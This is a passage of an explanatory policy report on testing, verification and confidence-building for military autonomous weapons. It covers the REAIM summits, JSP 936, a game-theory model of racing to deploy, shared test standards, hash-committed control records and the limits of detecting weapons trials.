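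The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action. The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action (2024) committed its supporters to further discussion of test protocols and continuous monitoring, among other measures. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the third summit slipped from September 2025 to February 2026. It took place in A Coruña, Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document with provisions on robust testing, but the United States and China did not.

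**JSP 936**, issued in November 2024, is the British Ministry of Defence's internal directive on dependable AI. It binds the ministry's own staff and applies to companies through their contracts. It covers testing before use, monitoring in service and further checks after changes, and riskier projects need more senior approval.

Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper to the Geneva talks. It argued that people control a weapon through a series of decisions, not just at the moment of firing. These decisions run from design through testing, legal review and operator training to limits on each mission and an evaluation afterwards. The paper describes Australian practice and creates no new duty.

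| | Testing before use | Supervised first use | Monitoring after fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | Yes, especially for systems that learn or update |
| REAIM documents | Yes, in general terms | No | A subject for further work |
| JSP 936 | Yes, binding within the ministry | No general requirement | Yes |
| Australian system | Yes | No general requirement | Evaluation after use |

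All four documents ask for testing, but none appears to require a supervised period of first use. JSP 936 is probably the most useful to a reviewer, because a named official can be in breach of it. Governments that support the Political Declaration promise "rigorous" testing, but each government decides what is rigorous.

### Fear that a rival will deploy first

States have a reason to keep such promises vague. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* reports that the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned in August that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway".

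Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a state gains by rushing. Suppose a state values the outcome at 3 if both sides complete their trials, 1 if both rush, and 0 if it completes its trials while its rival rushes. If it rushes alone, it gets the weapon first but suffers more accidents, so it values that outcome at 2. Let p be the chance that the rival completes its trials. Testing is then worth 3p on average, and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Testing is better whenever p is above one half, so such a state would choose to test if it were reasonably confident that its rival was doing the same.

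Suppose rushing alone is worth 4, because a surprise could win the war. If p is the chance that the rival holds trials, rushing has an expected value of 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from holding trials. Reassurance about the rival's trials will therefore not help. The state would need an agreement with a good chance of catching cheats and a serious penalty for them.

Many weapons are probably closer to the first example than defence ministries tend to assume. An unreliable weapon endangers its owner's troops, as the Patriot did in 2003, and may start a fight that neither government wanted. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list unanticipated escalation as one of the new risks of autonomous weapons that use AI. A country whose patrol boats meet a rival's armed drones every week therefore has an interest in those drones being well tested, even though it would prefer that the rival had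 none.

A state cannot easily reassure a rival that its trials went well. The state has to keep its list of failures secret, and the rival has no reason to believe a simple announcement.

### Sharing methods but not results

States could agree on how to test without revealing how their weapons performed. Two defence ministries can now both report 300 clean runs even if one used ten times as many scenarios and so has much stronger evidence. A common reporting format would include the number of different scenarios, the software version, how runs are scored when an overseer steps in, and who approved changes to the pass mark. An enemy would learn little from most of these details.

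Some of the materials for common test standards already exist. The *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes realistic situations in the air, on land and at sea in which states might use autonomous weapons, with legal questions about each. Delegates worked through some of these scenarios in four workshops during the September session, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The scenarios are meant for legal discussion, so to turn one into a test, engineers would have to specify what the sensors see, vary the light, weather and civilians, and decide which responses count as failures. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) also lists a paper in which Brazil proposes using a standard from IEEE, an international engineers' association, to help build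 confidence between states.

Developers will train their software on any test scenarios that are published, much as students study published exam questions. States could instead publish only the types of situation to be tested and let each country's testers keep the specific examples secret. A neutral laboratory could also run secret tests on a finished weapon and announce only whether it passed. The laboratory wouldn't need the source code or training data that Türkiye refuses to share, but it would need the weapon itself, which few states would lend.

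Common standards seem most achievable among allies, who already share secrets and have to operate near each other's weapons. Between rivals, a standard mostly makes claims easier to compare without ensuring that they are true. It could also do harm if governments agreed on an easy test and then cited it as proof of safety.

### Records of who controlled an attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, suggested a way to check human control after the fact in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Their idea relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file gives a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. In outline, a scheme of this kind would work as follows:

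1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave and the time of each.
2. A computer calculates the hash of this record, and the state sends only the hash to an international body.
3. If someone later disputes the attack, the state shows inspectors the record.
4. The inspectors recalculate the hash. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the state sent the code.

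This protects secrets well, because a state opens only the records in dispute. It can't show that a record was true when it was made, or that an operator who pressed "approve" had looked at the target. Unrecorded attacks are a bigger gap. If inspectors opened 50 records at random and found human control in all of them, up to 6 per cent of recorded attacks could still plausibly have lacked it, and the inspectors would have learned nothing about unrecorded attacks.

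The same method would suit trials and be easier to apply there. Before the first run, a programme could deposit the hash of its test plan with a legislature's auditor or an ally. Afterwards it could show that the operating limits, the definition of failure and the pass mark had not changed.

### Whether outsiders could see the tests

Some supporters of a ban argue that cheating would be hard to hide because a reliable autonomous weapon needs large-scale testing. This argument has some merit, since showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 300 days at ten runs a day. Satellites could photograph the target vehicles and the aircraft, and other states might pick up the radio signals.

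Observers watching from above would see a weapon move, but a ban would depend on who chose the target. A nuclear test ban forbids the explosion itself, which instruments on the other side of the world can detect. A drone that selects a dummy tank by itself looks the same from above as one whose operator selected the tank. The number of drones helps a little, since one person can't individually steer 500 of them. But light shows fly thousands of drones along programmed paths, so a large swarm is evidence of automated flight, not automated targeting. Developers can also do much of their testing in simulation, with recorded images, or by logging which targets the software would have chosen during what appears to be an ordinary reconnaissance flight.

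A worse problem for a ban that relies on detecting tests is that inspectors would be most likely to catch a state that tested properly. A careful state would need those 300 days, while a reckless one could field its weapon after 30 runs, which take three days. A state determined to cheat would therefore have a reason to test less. Detecting tests is more promising for large ships and jets, which need long trials and are hard to conceal, than for small drones that a team can test in a warehouse.

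If states do not agree on a ban, they could reduce suspicion about tests by announcing them in advance. The Vienna Document of 2011 provides for European states to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises. A similar notice for trials of autonomous weapons could include the place, the dates, the type of weapon and whether an overseer can stop it. Such notices would work only between governments that wanted to reassure each other. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the troops near the Ukrainian border, and Russia did not answer.
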